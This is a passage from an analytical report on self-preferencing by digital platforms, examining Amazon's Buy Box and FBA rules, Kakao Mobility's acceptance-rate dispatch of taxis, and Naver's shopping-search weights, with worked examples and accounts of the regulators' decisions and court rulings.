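The evidence for a loop is better for FBA as a whole. Sellers who wanted to be visible had a reason to buy FBA. More goods with the Prime badge made membership more attractive, and more members made the badge more valuable to sellers. Radic and Manne summarise the authority's account of this cycle, which borrowed Amazon's own word for it, "flywheel". They reject the authority's conclusions and dispute whether the cycle is artificial, since in their view Prime and FBA may simply work better together.

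Lombardi reports that as Amazon's delivery network grew, outside couriers' share of deliveries fell from 100% in 2016 to between 30% and 40% in 2019. Some of this growth may have come from better service, since a van that delivers more parcels on a street needs less time for each. But better delivery alone does not easily explain sellers' choices. Amazon's storage and shipping prices rose considerably in those years, and most sellers still used FBA. Most merchants in the investigation also vouched for the quality of some competing services but said they would stay with Amazon's for the visibility.

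This loop had limits. Radic and Manne cite figures from the Italian decision that 40% to 45% of independent sellers did not use FBA, and that Amazon did not deliver about 40 of the top 100 products on its Italian site. They conclude that FBA was a convenience sellers could do without, for example by cutting their prices. The figure for top products is stronger evidence, since many sellers without FBA may sell very little.

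Even so, the figure is compatible with the Commission's comparison. A brand that is the only seller of its product can do well without FBA because it has no FBA competitor on the page, whereas a shop that sells the same headphones as five others is compared with any of them that use FBA.

### Should a seller answer for Amazon's late parcel?

There is a good argument for the exemption. Amazon stores FBA parcels and arranges their delivery, so counting a late delivery against the seller would usually punish the seller for Amazon's mistake.

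Whether leaving Amazon's late deliveries out of an FBA seller's score makes the score more accurate depends on which sellers are being compared. In an invented example, two sellers each have 1,000 orders and make five mistakes of their own, such as sending the wrong item. Amazon delivers 20 of the FBA seller's parcels late, while the other seller's courier delivers 15 late.

| What the platform counts | FBA seller's faults | Self-shipping seller's faults | Who ranks higher |
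|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 25 | 20 | Self-shipping seller |
| All faults except late FBA parcels | 5 | 20 | FBA seller |
| Only the sellers' own mistakes | 5 | 5 | Neither |

The exemption puts the exempted seller ahead of the self-shipping seller, even though the self-shipping seller's customers have fewer problems. Ignoring late parcels for both sellers would treat them alike, but buyers care about delivery and could then learn nothing about it from the score.

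The exemption does, however, help Amazon compare FBA sellers with each other. Suppose one makes five mistakes of its own and another makes ten. The number of late parcels will typically vary by four or five in either direction by chance, which is about as large as the real difference between the two sellers. Excluding late parcels therefore makes it easier to see which seller is better. But it also makes scores misleading when the Buy Box compares FBA sellers with other sellers.

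Amazon could resolve much of the dispute by using separate scores for separate decisions. A late FBA parcel is a poor reason to suspend the seller's account, but it suggests that the next parcel from the same warehouse may also be late, and Amazon can use that when it decides which offer to show. The Italian authority's remedy, which applies the same standards and monitoring to both groups, would allow separate scores.

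Amazon also did not consistently apply the principle that sellers should not answer for faults outside their control. Sellers who ship their own orders can apply for Seller Fulfilled Prime, a programme that lets them use the Prime badge. At the time of the Commission's decision, Amazon had approved only one carrier for the programme on each European site that offered it, and Amazon negotiated the terms. Sellers in the programme could therefore lose the badge because of a carrier they had not chosen. Under that principle, they had nearly as good a claim to an exemption as FBA sellers.

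#### FBA as a sign of quality

Radic and Manne defend the exemption on different grounds. They suggest that Amazon may have learned from experience that no other service is as reliable as FBA, so a seller's choice of FBA is itself an advance measure of quality. Amazon would then save the cost of constant checks. They expect monitoring outside delivery firms to cost more than monitoring Amazon's own operations.

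A platform that knows little about a new offer can reasonably assume it will perform like similar ones. But later results should be able to change that assumption, and Amazon's fixed rating of 100% did not allow this. The argument about cost is also weaker than it sounds, because Amazon was already measuring the sellers who shipped for themselves. The parcels it left out of the score were in its own warehouses, where it could observe them most easily.

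There is little evidence on whether FBA was better. According to Lombardi, the Italian authority held that Amazon had failed to show that it was. *Improving the contestability of e-commerce in two jurisdictions* (Scott Morton, 2023), a policy paper by an economist who discloses earlier consulting work for Amazon, gives some American figures. They come from a complaint filed against Amazon in September 2023 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, and 17 states. The complaint cites Amazon's internal analyses.

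In the last quarter before Amazon closed Seller Fulfilled Prime to new American sellers in 2019, participants who used independent logistics firms met its delivery requirement 98.4% of the time, compared with 96% for all participants. These sellers had already qualified for the programme, so they were probably better than average, and the paper gives no matching figure for FBA. We therefore can't conclude that the independent services were as good as Amazon's, but some were good enough for Prime, which makes it hard to justify a rule that gave credit only for FBA.

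### The Italian fine in court

Amazon challenged the Italian decision before the regional administrative court for Lazio, which ruled on 2 September 2025. The court upheld the finding that Amazon had abused a dominant position, according to *Abuse of dominant position and self-preferencing*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The court agreed that Amazon had used its marketplace to increase sellers' demand for FBA, at the expense of competing logistics services. It also rejected Amazon's argument that the Commission's proceedings left Italy without jurisdiction.

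Amazon won on the size of the fine. The authority had raised the basic amount by 50%, the most its guidelines allow, and justified this only by citing Amazon's worldwide turnover. The court found this justification insufficient and removed the increase. In January 2026 the authority set the fine at €752.4 million, as PYMNTS's *Italian Watchdog Cuts Amazon's Record Antitrust Fine* (2026) reports.

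TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports that both Amazon and the authority have appealed against the ruling to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. In February, *Amazon files appeal against reduced €752 million Italian antitrust fine* (Boyce, 2026) reported a new appeal by Amazon against the reduced fine.

Whether the authority acted too late against Amazon could matter more than any of the arguments about scores. La Repubblica's *Maxi multa contro Amazon* reports that Italy's Constitutional Court is to decide a dispute over this question, which involves a 90-day limit that the EU's Court of Justice considers too rigid. The article probably concerns this fine, since it mentions Amazon's appeals to both the regional court and the Council of State.

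The court case is mainly about competition between delivery services, so even a final victory for the authority would not establish that the Buy Box picked worse sellers. The Commission's comparison of offers with the same price, rating and speed is more useful for that question.

### Equal criteria in the rest of Europe

The Commission ended its own case on 20 December 2022 without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. Amazon offered commitments, and the Commission made them legally binding. They apply to Amazon's sites in the European Economic Area, but the commitments on the Buy Box and Prime exclude Italy because of the Italian decision.

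Amazon must choose the Featured Offer by objectively verifiable criteria that do not discriminate between sellers, and it may no longer consider Prime eligibility or the Prime badge. The criteria for Prime must also treat sellers equally, and Prime sellers can choose their own carriers and negotiate prices with them. If a competing offer differs in price or delivery time, Amazon must display it as a second offer next to the first.

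The rule on equal criteria for the Featured Offer runs until about the middle of 2028, and the rules on Prime and the second offer run for two more years. An independent trustee monitors Amazon and receives complaints from sellers and carriers. If Amazon breaks the commitments, it faces a daily penalty of 5% of its average daily turnover. The Commission chose this level partly because Amazon keeps control of the platform and could look for ways around the rules.

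The commitments require equal criteria, so a better test of compliance than Buy Box shares is whether an FBA offer still wins more often than a self-shipped one with the same price, delivery time and measured record. Shares alone are not enough because FBA offers could win most of the time under equal criteria if they are cheaper or arrive sooner. Amazon also has to report how often the second offer appears and how shoppers respond to it, which provides another check.

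Equal criteria also do not reverse the choices sellers made under the old ones. Lombardi expects the Italian remedies to have limited effects because most sellers have already adopted FBA, and switching to another service, or using two at once, is expensive. The lead that remains after the platform removes its adjustment depends on γ in the worked example, but here it also depends on how much it costs a seller to move its stock out of Amazon's warehouses.

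The American complaint alleges that Amazon also makes an offer ineligible for the Buy Box if the seller charges less for the same product on a competing site. If so, a seller can lose most of its sales on Amazon without changing its price or service there. Scott Morton objects to this use of the Buy Box, but not to Amazon demoting sellers who charge too much on its own site, which protects its customers.

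## Kakao Mobility and the acceptance rate that decided which taxi got the call

Kakao Mobility, which runs South Korea's dominant taxi app, measured every driver by acceptance rate, whereas Amazon exempted some sellers from its performance measures. Kakao's drivers worked under different conditions, and the dispute is over whether their acceptance rates were comparable.

Passengers can order two kinds of ride on Kakao Mobility's app, Kakao T. A *general call* costs nothing beyond the fare, and any taxi driver on the app can take it. A *Blue call* adds a fee of up to 3,000 won (about two dollars) and goes only to taxis in the company's franchise, Kakao T Blue, which launched in March 2019. Drivers in the franchise, called *affiliated* drivers, can take both. In February 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission, which later ran the test-shop experiment, decided to fine Kakao Mobility for steering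 general calls to affiliated drivers. A court annulled the decision in 2025, and the commission appealed.

### The dispatch rule before and after April 2020

Until April 2020, the app sent a general call mainly to the driver who could reach the passenger soonest, according to Eunju Lee's *'Secret Preferential Treatment for Own Employees' at Kakao Mobility*. After that, the first offer also depended on the driver's *acceptance rate*, the share of offered calls the driver had accepted. Drivers above a threshold of 40% or 50% had priority, so a taxi further away could get the call ahead of a nearer one.

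The commission did not consider the earlier rule neutral either. *Kakao Mobility's 'Secret Preferential Treatment'*, a second article by Lee, lists two other practices that the commission found. From March 2019 to mid-April 2020, the app gave priority to an affiliated driver who could arrive within a certain time. It also kept some trips of less than a kilometre, which earn little, away from affiliated drivers. Choi reports in *Kakao Mobility Faces 'Heavy Fine' Blow, Takes Strong Administrative Lawsuit Stance* that Kakao said these were temporary tests on all taxis, affiliated or not.

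Kakao also said that it had taken acceptance rates into account since 2017, two years before the franchise existed. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that it invented the measure to favour its own taxis. But a measure that compared drivers fairly in 2017 could have become unfair in 2019, even with the same formula, because a new group of drivers worked under different rules.

### One rate for two ways of working

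The app assigned calls to affiliated drivers automatically, while other drivers saw the destination and had five seconds to decide. The acceptance rate therefore reflected the choices of unaffiliated drivers, but for affiliated drivers it mostly reflected the terms of a franchise contract.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Driver A is affiliated and Driver B is not. They are equally willing to work, and each would take 60 of every 100 calls if given the destination and enough time to decide. The app assigns A all 100 calls and A cancels five, so A's acceptance rate is 95%. Of B's 100 calls, 25 arrive while B is carrying a passenger from another app. B wants to take 45 of the other 75 but misses ten of those because five seconds is too short to read a screen safely in traffic. B's acceptance rate is therefore 35%, and the two drivers would swap rates if they swapped contracts.

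B's rate also depends on what the platform counts as an offer:

| Calls that count as offers to B | B's acceptance rate | Priority at a 40% threshold | Priority at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 35% | No | No |
| Only those that arrive when B is free | 47% | Yes | No |
| Only those that B is free to take and has time to answer | 54% | Yes | Yes |

B behaves the same way in all three rows. The second row describes a situation that does occur, since Kakao itself partly attributed non-affiliated drivers' lower acceptance rates to calls that reach them while they are using other apps. Counting these calls as refusals is hard to defend, whatever one thinks of drivers who turn down short trips.

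Kakao's own experience suggests that affiliated drivers accept more calls because the calls are assigned to them automatically. *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in its summary of the court case, instead attributes the difference to drivers not seeing where a passenger is going. But when Kakao hid destinations in a service it launched in 2018, drivers accepted far fewer calls, according to Seungjin Lee in *Kakao Mobility "Franchise Taxis Contribute to Resolving Ride Refusal Issues"*. Two other taxi apps, run by a company whose largest shareholder is the city of Seoul, also hid destinations, and drivers turned the apps off. Hiding the destination therefore lowers acceptance among drivers who are free to refuse.

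This also rules out the simplest remedy, which is to hide destinations from all drivers. Unless Kakao also took away the right to refuse calls, drivers might ignore the app at the busiest hours.

### Why a review of the source code found no discrimination

In January 2022, Kakao set up a Mobility Transparency Committee to examine its dispatch system. Its seven members, all recommended by others, were experts in fields such as data, AI and transport, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility Launches Win-Win Advisory and Mobility Transparency Committee*. The committee read the source code, checked the live servers unannounced and analysed 1.7 billion call records. In September it announced that it had found no logic that discriminated by franchise status or trip length, as Kang reports in *Kakao T Announces No Discrimination Based on Franchise Status or Distance*. The dispatch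 process had no variable that distinguished affiliated taxis from others, according to Kang's *KakaoT Dispatch Algorithm Claims No Discrimination... So Why Does Boarding Difficulty Persist?*.

All of this can be true while affiliated drivers still get most of the calls. In the invented example, the code uses only two numbers, 95 and 35. It would give B priority if B had the 95, so it treats equal numbers equally. The difference arose earlier, when the platform recorded an automatic assignment and a five-second decision in the same column. If nearly all affiliated drivers are above the threshold and most others are below it, "high rates first" and "affiliated drivers first" produce nearly the same list.

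The committee noticed the gap in acceptance rates but attributed it to non-affiliated drivers' greater freedom of choice, and concluded that this was hard to call discrimination. Its disagreement with the commission was therefore about whether the two groups' rates are comparable, which reading more code would not resolve. The review also began almost two years after the alleged priority rule of 2019 had ended, so a favorable result for the system in 2022 is weak evidence about that earlier rule.

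#### A good forecast and a poor measure of diligence

The best argument for Kakao's rule is that the acceptance rate only had to predict whether the next offer would produce a taxi, not measure the driver's character. An offer to A will produce one 95% of the time, and an offer to B 35% of the time. The conditions that produced these rates will still apply to the next call, so the forecast is right. Amazon's assumed rating of 100% can't be defended this way, because no customers had given it.

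But Kakao's chief executive also defended the rate as fair. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission's Decision on Kakao Should Also Consider Its Efforts*, the executive argued that removing the difference between drivers who pick their calls and those who "work hard" would be a kind of reverse discrimination. The rate does not support that claim, because a driver can have a high rate either by working hard or by using an app that leaves no choice.

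Even as a forecast, a driver's overall acceptance rate is crude. Suppose B accepts 90% of long trips and very few short ones. For a long trip to the airport, B is almost as likely as A to accept, and may be closer. The platform knows the destination before it offers the call, so it could use B's acceptance rate for similar trips. A threshold on the overall rate ignores this information, so a nearby driver who would have accepted the trip may never be offered it.

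### What the commission found

According to Lee, the company's check before the change found that about 73% of dispatches would go to affiliated drivers and 27% to others. Employees wrote in work chats that if people learned of the priority for franchise drivers, "the KFTC will catch us" (the KFTC is the commission). Kakao also did not tell drivers about the change. This is good evidence that people in the company knew which drivers would gain. But judging how much the rule itself contributed to the 73% share requires knowing how many of the available taxis were affiliated.

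To measure the effect on drivers, the commission compared their rides and incomes from May 2019 to July 2021. Affiliated drivers completed between 35 and 321 more rides a month than unaffiliated drivers and earned between 1.04 and 2.21 times as much, according to the Korean submission in the OECD's *Monopolisation, Moat Building and Entrenchment Strategies* (2024). For a driver working 25 days a month, that is about 1 to 13 extra rides a day.

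The range is so wide that other differences between the groups matter. Kakao objected that the comparison ignored how long and how intensively people worked. Drivers who pay to join a franchise may well plan to spend more hours on the road. The figures are for rides through Kakao T, so they may also include Blue calls, which other drivers could not receive under any dispatch rule. The period also began almost a year before the April 2020 change, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the acceptance rate. Comparing the same drivers' figures per hour worked before and after they joined would have been more convincing.

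Kakao's franchise fleet grew to 24 times its size in two years, from 1,507 taxis at the end of 2019 (14.2% of all franchise taxis) to 36,253 at the end of 2021 (73.7%). The commission found that competing fleets began to shrink, but by its percentages competitors had about 9,100 taxis at the start of this period and 12,900 at the end. Their fleets may have peaked in between, but they still ended about 40% larger. Most of the new franchise taxis therefore added to the total number of franchise taxis, and relatively few can have come from competitors.

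#### The separate case about blocked calls

Some of the growth may have come from call blocking rather than the dispatch rule. Jeon and colleagues explain that, in another case, the commission found Kakao had demanded confidential business data from four competing franchises and blocked the drivers of those that refused from receiving general calls. If so, drivers had a strong reason to leave those franchises that had nothing to do with acceptance rates. The fine in that case is 15.1 billion won, down from 72.4 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Call Blocking' Abuse Kakao Mobility Fine Reduced*. Kakao is challenging it in the Seoul High Court. The company and some of its executives are also on criminal trial over the blocking and have argued that the law cannot force even a monopolist to share the source of its competitiveness, as 이데일리's *'콜 차단 의혹' 카카오모빌리티 "거래상 지위 남용 조건 충족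 안 해"* (2026) reports.

### How the loop worked through recruitment

The reinforcing loop through the acceptance rate, in which more calls raise a driver's rate and a higher rate brings more calls, is probably weak. An affiliated driver's rate is already close to its maximum, so another hundred automatic assignments hardly raise it. A non-affiliated driver who gets fewer offers might even become less choosy and accept a larger share of them, which would be a damping loop. For individual drivers, the rule resembles the constant weight w in the example of two equal sellers more than it resembles the loop strength γ.

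The stronger loop involved drivers' decisions to join the franchise. The commission told the OECD that the dispatch rule raised affiliated drivers' incomes, which attracted other drivers to the franchise, and that the larger fleet strengthened Kakao's hold on general calls too. Kakao's share of general calls rose from 92.99% in 2019 to 94.46% in 2021. The larger fleet's effect on general calls is the least certain step, because Kakao already had 93% of that market, which left little room for growth, and it could have gained a point and a half for many reasons.

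Such a loop can continue even though its benefits shrink. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each taxi would get 100 calls a month under equal treatment, the numbers of calls and taxis stay fixed, and the rule gives an affiliated taxi twice as many calls as an unaffiliated one.

| Share of taxis in the franchise | Calls per affiliated taxi | Calls per other taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 182 | 91 |
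| 40% | 143 | 71 |
| 70% | 118 | 59 |
| 100% | 100 | none left |

The first drivers to join get 82 more calls a month than they would under equal treatment. Once 70% have joined, members get only 18 more, while drivers who stay out get 41 fewer. The reason to join therefore shifts from getting ahead to avoiding falling behind. If everyone joins, each driver is back at 100 calls a month but has to pay whatever the franchise charges.

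Real drivers had other reasons to join, including the Blue calls, and other reasons to stay out, such as wanting to choose their own trips. The table also assumes that the dispatch advantage stays at two to one. Still, it shows why an income gap measured at one moment is a poor guide to whether drivers benefit from the system as a whole, because the gap is two to one in each of the first three rows while everyone's number of calls falls.

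### Did passengers wait less?

Kakao defends its use of acceptance rates mainly by citing benefits to passengers. It argued that sending the nearest taxi would work if drivers never refused calls, but many did, and each refusal made the passenger wait while the app tried another driver. After the change in April 2020, the share of calls matched with a taxi rose by nine percentage points, and the average time until a driver was assigned fell by 43%, from 15 seconds to 8.

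The commission looked at a different part of the wait, the time the taxi then took to arrive. It found that this time generally increased, because the priority for high acceptance rates brought taxis from further away. Kakao and the commission can both be right, because a passenger's total wait is the sum of the two times.

The 43% saving sounds impressive mainly because the original wait was so short. It amounts to seven seconds, in which a taxi travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres. If the chosen taxi starts more than 60 metres further from the passenger, the longer drive cancels out the saving.

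The nine points are a much better argument, because nine more passengers in every hundred got a taxi, and many of the others would presumably accept an extra minute's wait for that chance. The city of Seoul surveyed 841 calls, and the results support the idea that affiliated taxis filled a real gap. Lim, in *'Kakao Taxi' Selects Long-Distance Passengers*, reports that on weekday nights only 23% of short trips out of the centre found a taxi, half the rate for long ones. In the same survey, affiliated taxis took 46.2% of the short general calls and 31.1% of the long ones. Kakao cited this as proof that affiliated taxis served passengers whom other drivers refused, and the pattern would be hard to explain if the app were simply giving its own drivers the best trips.

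The survey cannot show that using the acceptance rate to assign calls raised the success rate. The franchise was adding thousands of drivers who could not easily refuse a call, and this alone would raise the success rate under almost any dispatch rule. The change also came early in the pandemic, when demand for taxis was unusual. Kakao also said it matched 18 million more calls a month than before, but a nine-point gain would produce that many only if there were 200 million requests a month. Kakao estimates that Seoul has about 750,000 taxi rides a day, which is about 23 million a month. Much of the increase therefore probably came from people using the app more, unless Kakao counted each offer to a driver as a call.

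Kakao could have tested this by using the old rule in some districts or weeks and the new rule in others, then comparing passengers' total wait times and the number left without a taxi. Neither side appears to have presented such a comparison.

### The fine in court

The commission first announced a fine of 25.7 billion won and later set it at 27.1 billion, about $20 million. It also ordered Kakao to remove discriminatory elements from the dispatch system and to calculate the acceptance rate fairly. Kakao sued in July 2023, and on 22 May 2025 the Seoul High Court cancelled both the fine and the order, as The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility* reports.

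The fullest English account of the court's reasoning comes from Kim & Chang, the law firm that won the case for Kakao, so it focuses on the winning arguments. By this account, the court held that affiliated and non-affiliated drivers worked on such different terms that treating them differently was not discrimination. It also held that the commission had not specified what non-affiliated drivers had lost, and that its data on rides and incomes included factors unrelated to Kakao's conduct. According to Jeon and colleagues, who work at another firm, the court also appears to have accepted Kakao's explanation that the rule was meant to find a taxi likely to take the call, and to have seen no intent to favour one group.

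The criticism of the income data seems right, given everything else that differed between the drivers. The point about comparability is odder, because if the two groups' conditions were too different to compare, that is also a reason not to rank them by one acceptance rate, at least as a reward for good service. The objection doesn't apply if the rate is used to forecast who will take the call, so the court's two points are consistent only if the rate was purely a forecast.

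The ruling also does not show that there was no loop. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025), the guide to which Jeon and colleagues contributed, explains in another chapter that the commission must prove the violation to a high probability in a Korean lawsuit of this kind, so a court can find the proof too weak without finding that drivers lost nothing.

The commission appealed to the Supreme Court (Jenny Lee, 2025, *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling*), and the case was still pending at the end of November 2026 (조, 2026, *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서⋯소송 수년, 비용ㆍ낙인은 기업 몫*). The same court has already sided with Naver in the commission's case over shopping search (IFLR, *South Korea*), though that case involved a different kind of ranking.

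Kakao has made some concessions to its critics. In November 2023, after talks with four taxi organisations, it decided to revise how it calculates the acceptance rate and to run a nearest-taxi dispatch system alongside the existing one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility Overhauls Dispatch Policy... Simultaneous Priority Dispatch Based on Shortest Distance*. How much this helps non-affiliated drivers depends on details such as whether missing a call while carrying a passenger still counts as a refusal.

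## Naver and Coupang and the weights, positions and reviews in shopping search

Kakao's dispatch code had no rule that mentioned affiliated taxis, so that dispute was about what the acceptance rate measured. By contrast, the Korea Fair Trade Commission accused Naver, South Korea's largest search engine, of writing rules into its shopping search that favored its own marketplace over others. The commission announced a fine in October 2020, and five years later the Supreme Court overturned a ruling that had upheld it. Coupang, the country's largest online shop, is fighting a much bigger fine over its search rankings.

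Naver has two shopping businesses. Naver Shopping is a comparison service that lists products from many online shops and sends buyers to the shop selling the product they click on. It had more than 70% of the market for such services. In 2012 Naver also opened a marketplace for independent sellers, now called Smart Store. Naver Shopping lists Smart Store's products alongside those of rival marketplaces such as Gmarket, 11st, Auction and Interpark, so Naver ranks its own marketplace against its competitors.

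### From 20 million products to 120

Song Sang-min, who headed the commission's market surveillance bureau, explained how Naver ranked products at a press conference in October 2020. A search for an autumn coat, for example, could match as many as 20 million products. Naver first scored them for relevance. According to the Korean submission in the OECD's *Abuse of dominance in digital markets* (2020), this score reflected how well a product suited the search and how popular it was. Naver then scored the top 300 products again with a "diversity function" and put the best 120 on the first three pages, 40 to a page.

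Song said that most people look only at the first page and that the rest stop by the third. The second step therefore determined which 120 of 300 relevant products had much chance of a sale. The commission objected to five changes Naver made to this step.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Around April 2012 | Products on rival marketplaces get a weight below 1 |
| July 2012 | Naver's marketplace gets at least 6 of the 40 places on each page, and from December at least 8 |
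| January 2013 | Naver multiplies the sales index of its own marketplace's products by 1.5 |
| September 2013 | A "same mall" rule counts each rival marketplace as one shop, but each seller on Naver's marketplace as a separate shop |
| 2015 | Naver relaxes a limit on the number of its own marketplace's products |

Some of these measures ended in September 2013. Others lasted until August 2020, when Naver introduced a ranking system based on AI.

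### Weights, guaranteed places and the 1.5 multiplier

The lower weights for rivals applied only from February to May 2012, according to Asia Economy's *'Naver Search Manipulation' 26.63 Billion Won Fine Back to Square One*. The commission did not give their size. A weight of 0.9, for example, would turn a rival product's 80 points into 72. Lowering rivals' weights resembles the constant advantage w in the example of two equal sellers.

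Guaranteed places work differently because products are selected for them regardless of score. Eight guaranteed places out of 40 give those products 20% of the page, however low they score. But the sales from those places are still recorded, and over time they may raise a product's score enough for it to keep its place without the guarantee. A regulator who first examined the ranking at that point would find a popular product ranked under the same rules as its competitors.

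News reports often describe the 1.5 multiplier as a weight on Naver's products, as does Joo in *Naver Prioritizes 'Own Shopping and Videos' via Artificial Search Algorithm*. Song said that it applied only to the *sales index*, the part of the score that reflects past sales. This limits the multiplier's effect on the total score but ties it directly to the feedback loop. Suppose a product gets 60 points for relevance and the platform adds its sales index. A product without sales scores 60 on any marketplace. With an index of 40, a rival's product scores 100 and Naver's scores 120. The bonus goes to products that already sell, and each further sale raises a Naver product's score 1.5 times as much as a rival's.

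Naver has not published the formula. If it multiplies the parts of the score instead of adding them, the factor of 1.5 gives every Naver product with sales the same proportional advantage and does not strengthen the feedback loop. Either way, past sales demonstrably affected the ranking through the sales index, a link that was only inferred in the Amazon case.

Naver disputed the commission's account, saying that it gave weights to all shops that supplied sales data (Lee, *Naver Responds to Fair Trade Commission Fine*). Both accounts could be true if every such shop got some weight and Naver's marketplace got an extra one. Rewarding shops for sharing data is reasonable, because a platform can't count sales it doesn't know about, but Naver always has the data from its own marketplace.

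### One mall or a thousand shops

The same-mall rule lowered a product's rank if it directly followed another product from the same shop. Without such a rule, one large shop could fill the page. Deciding what counts as a shop was the difficulty.

Naver counted all of Gmarket as one shop, so if three independent Gmarket sellers held the first three places for a search, the second and third would move down. If the same sellers had offered the same goods through Smart Store, Naver would have counted three shops and left them in place.

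The rule also hurt a rival marketplace more as it became more successful. If products appeared in random order, about 10% of a marketplace's products would directly follow another of its own when it supplied 10% of all products, and about 40% when it supplied 40%. For the rivals this was a damping loop, in which more exposure led to more penalties. Smart Store largely escaped it because its products rarely followed another from the same small seller.

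Naver argued in its defence that it applied the rule equally to every business that had a contract with Naver Shopping. Gmarket had such a contract, but its individual sellers did not. The principle is consistent, but it has little to do with what shoppers see, because a page showing three coats from three Gmarket sellers is as diverse as one showing three coats from three Smart Store sellers.

The commission also accused Naver of a double standard. Naver used no diversity function in its video search, where more than 80% of the results came from its own service, Naver TV.

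#### Naver's own simulation

The best evidence on the effect of the same-mall rule comes from a simulation Naver ran. Around the time Naver introduced the rule, members of parliament asked what share of the top ten results came from its own marketplace, Smart Store. Naver staff noticed that the share was high and considered applying the same standard to Smart Store as to its rivals. Naver dropped the idea after the simulation showed that the number of Smart Store products would fall from four to fewer than one in the top ten, and from seven to fewer than 1.5 on the first page.

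More than three quarters of Smart Store's places on the first page therefore depended on one rule. The simulation, as Song described it, applied the strict standard to everyone. Naver could also have treated marketplaces equally by applying the lenient standard and counting each Gmarket seller as a separate shop. Smart Store might then have kept more than 1.5 places.

Naver at one point limited the number of Smart Store products in its search results, because they could have flooded the page. In 2015, before launching its payment service, Naver Pay, it raised the limit from eight products to ten after the executive in charge of that service asked for more exposure. Naver said this only eased a restriction that no other marketplace faced. That is a fair point about the limit itself, but Smart Store needed a limit partly because most of the same-mall rule did not apply to it.

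### The growth from 2015 to 2018

Joo reports that Smart Store's share of exposure in Naver's shopping results rose from 12.68% in March 2015 to 26.20% in March 2018, while the share of the four largest rival marketplaces fell from 42.23% to 33.04%. Naver showed about three Smart Store products for every ten from those rivals at the start of the period and about eight at the end. The four rivals' loss accounts for about two thirds of Smart Store's gain, and the rest came from other shops.

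By March 2015, Naver had introduced every change on the commission's list except perhaps the relaxed limit. Raising the limit from eight products to ten can increase the number on a page by at most a quarter, since a page with fewer than eight doesn't change. If the limit applied per page, as the guarantee did, this could have raised Smart Store's share from 12.68% to at most 15.85%, so something else must explain most of the increase to 26.20%.

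A reinforcing loop could have produced this growth, since the same-mall rule was in force for all three years. But Smart Store may also have attracted sellers for other reasons. Naver changed its fees in 2014, and Naver Pay made buying easier from 2015. When a journalist at the press conference asked whether Naver Pay had contributed to the growth, Song explained how important the top places are but did not estimate how much Naver Pay had contributed.

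### The commission's picture of the loop

The commission's decision included a diagram of reinforcing loops between Naver's ranking practice, sellers' choice of marketplace and the exclusion of rivals. Wolters Kluwer's *A Cursory Overview of Self-Preferencing in Korea* reproduces the diagram. The commission later put the argument into words in its guidelines for online platforms, using an imaginary "Company A" that closely resembles Naver. The OECD's *Algorithmic competition* (2023) contains an English version.

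Company A shows products from its own marketplace higher in the results, so shoppers buy more of them. This starts what the commission calls a virtuous cycle, in which more buyers attract more sellers, who in turn attract more buyers. Rival marketplaces enter a vicious cycle in which they get less exposure and lose sellers, their range shrinks, and buyers leave.

This loop is larger than the one in the sales index, where a coat that sells well on Smart Store rises in the ranking and can then sell more. Here, a seller who sees Smart Store coats near the top may open a shop there. The shop's products can raise Smart Store's share of exposure even if no existing product moves up. Sellers can also use several marketplaces at once, so this virtuous cycle can run without a vicious one in which Gmarket loses sellers.

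The commission's investigators also argued that there was a further loop, in which Naver's gains among marketplaces strengthened Naver Shopping against other comparison services, such as Danawa and Enuri. The commission rejected this argument. According to Song, the commissioners seem to have considered the effect too small.

### What the Supreme Court wanted the commission to prove

The Seoul High Court dismissed Naver's lawsuit in December 2022. On 16 October 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision and sent the case back. It was the Supreme Court's first ruling on self-preferencing by an online platform, according to Kim & Chang, the law firm that represented Naver.

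In *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025), the Supreme Court of Korea accepted the finding that Naver had ranked Smart Store's sellers more favourably than sellers on rival marketplaces. But it found no legal basis for requiring a platform to treat other companies' services as well as its own merely because it dominates a market. To show that unequal treatment is an abuse of dominance, the commission must prove that the platform intends to restrict competition and that there is a concrete risk it will do so, for example through higher prices, less innovation or fewer strong competitors.

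#### Growth and its causes

The High Court had relied on Smart Store's growing faster than its rivals in market share, sales and number of sellers. The Supreme Court held that the lower court should have examined whether this growth came from the ranking changes, from Naver competing well or from the general expansion of online shopping.

It also cited evidence against a vicious cycle. Rival marketplaces got relatively little of their business through Naver Shopping, since most of their buyers came to them directly. Their sales rose steadily, they kept their sellers, and strong newcomers established themselves in the market.

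These facts are better evidence about harm to rivals than about Naver's gain. Suppose a rival got 20% of its sales through Naver Shopping (an invented figure), and those sales fell by 22%, matching the fall in the four rivals' share of exposure. The rival would lose 4.4% of its total sales, which it might hardly notice in a growing market. Smart Store was new and may have found most of its buyers through Naver, so doubling its exposure could have nearly doubled its sales. The loop could therefore have been strong for Smart Store while doing little damage to Gmarket, and competition law is mainly concerned with the damage.

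Naver's simulation is good evidence that the rule affected exposure. The commission lacked equally good evidence that exposure made the marketplace grow. Data on sellers who offered the same product at the same price on both Smart Store and Gmarket could have helped. Since the product and seller are identical, a difference in sales through Naver Shopping would have to come from rank or from the marketplaces themselves. Comparing that difference before and after a rule change would help to separate these two causes.

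#### Five changes out of fifty

Naver said that it had improved its shopping search more than 50 times between 2010 and 2017, and that the commission had arbitrarily picked five of these changes. The Supreme Court agreed that this was a problem, warning that judging Naver's intent from a few selected changes could be misleading. It also considered it normal business for a search company to study how a change affects what users see.

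The objection is sound if investigators select changes by their results. If each of 50 neutral changes has an even chance of helping Naver, about 25 will help it, and investigators could easily pick five of those. But Song said that the investigators chose these five because internal documents clearly showed an intention to support Naver's marketplace. One document described the marketplace's guaranteed share of the results as a "privilege". The commission had also invited Naver to name any of the 50 changes that favoured competitors, and Song had not heard of an answer.

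The combined effect of all 50 changes would be more informative than the changes either side selected. Naver could have measured this by ranking the products in a sample of old searches under both the 2010 and 2017 rules. It ran simulations of this kind before changing its ranking.

#### What shoppers knew

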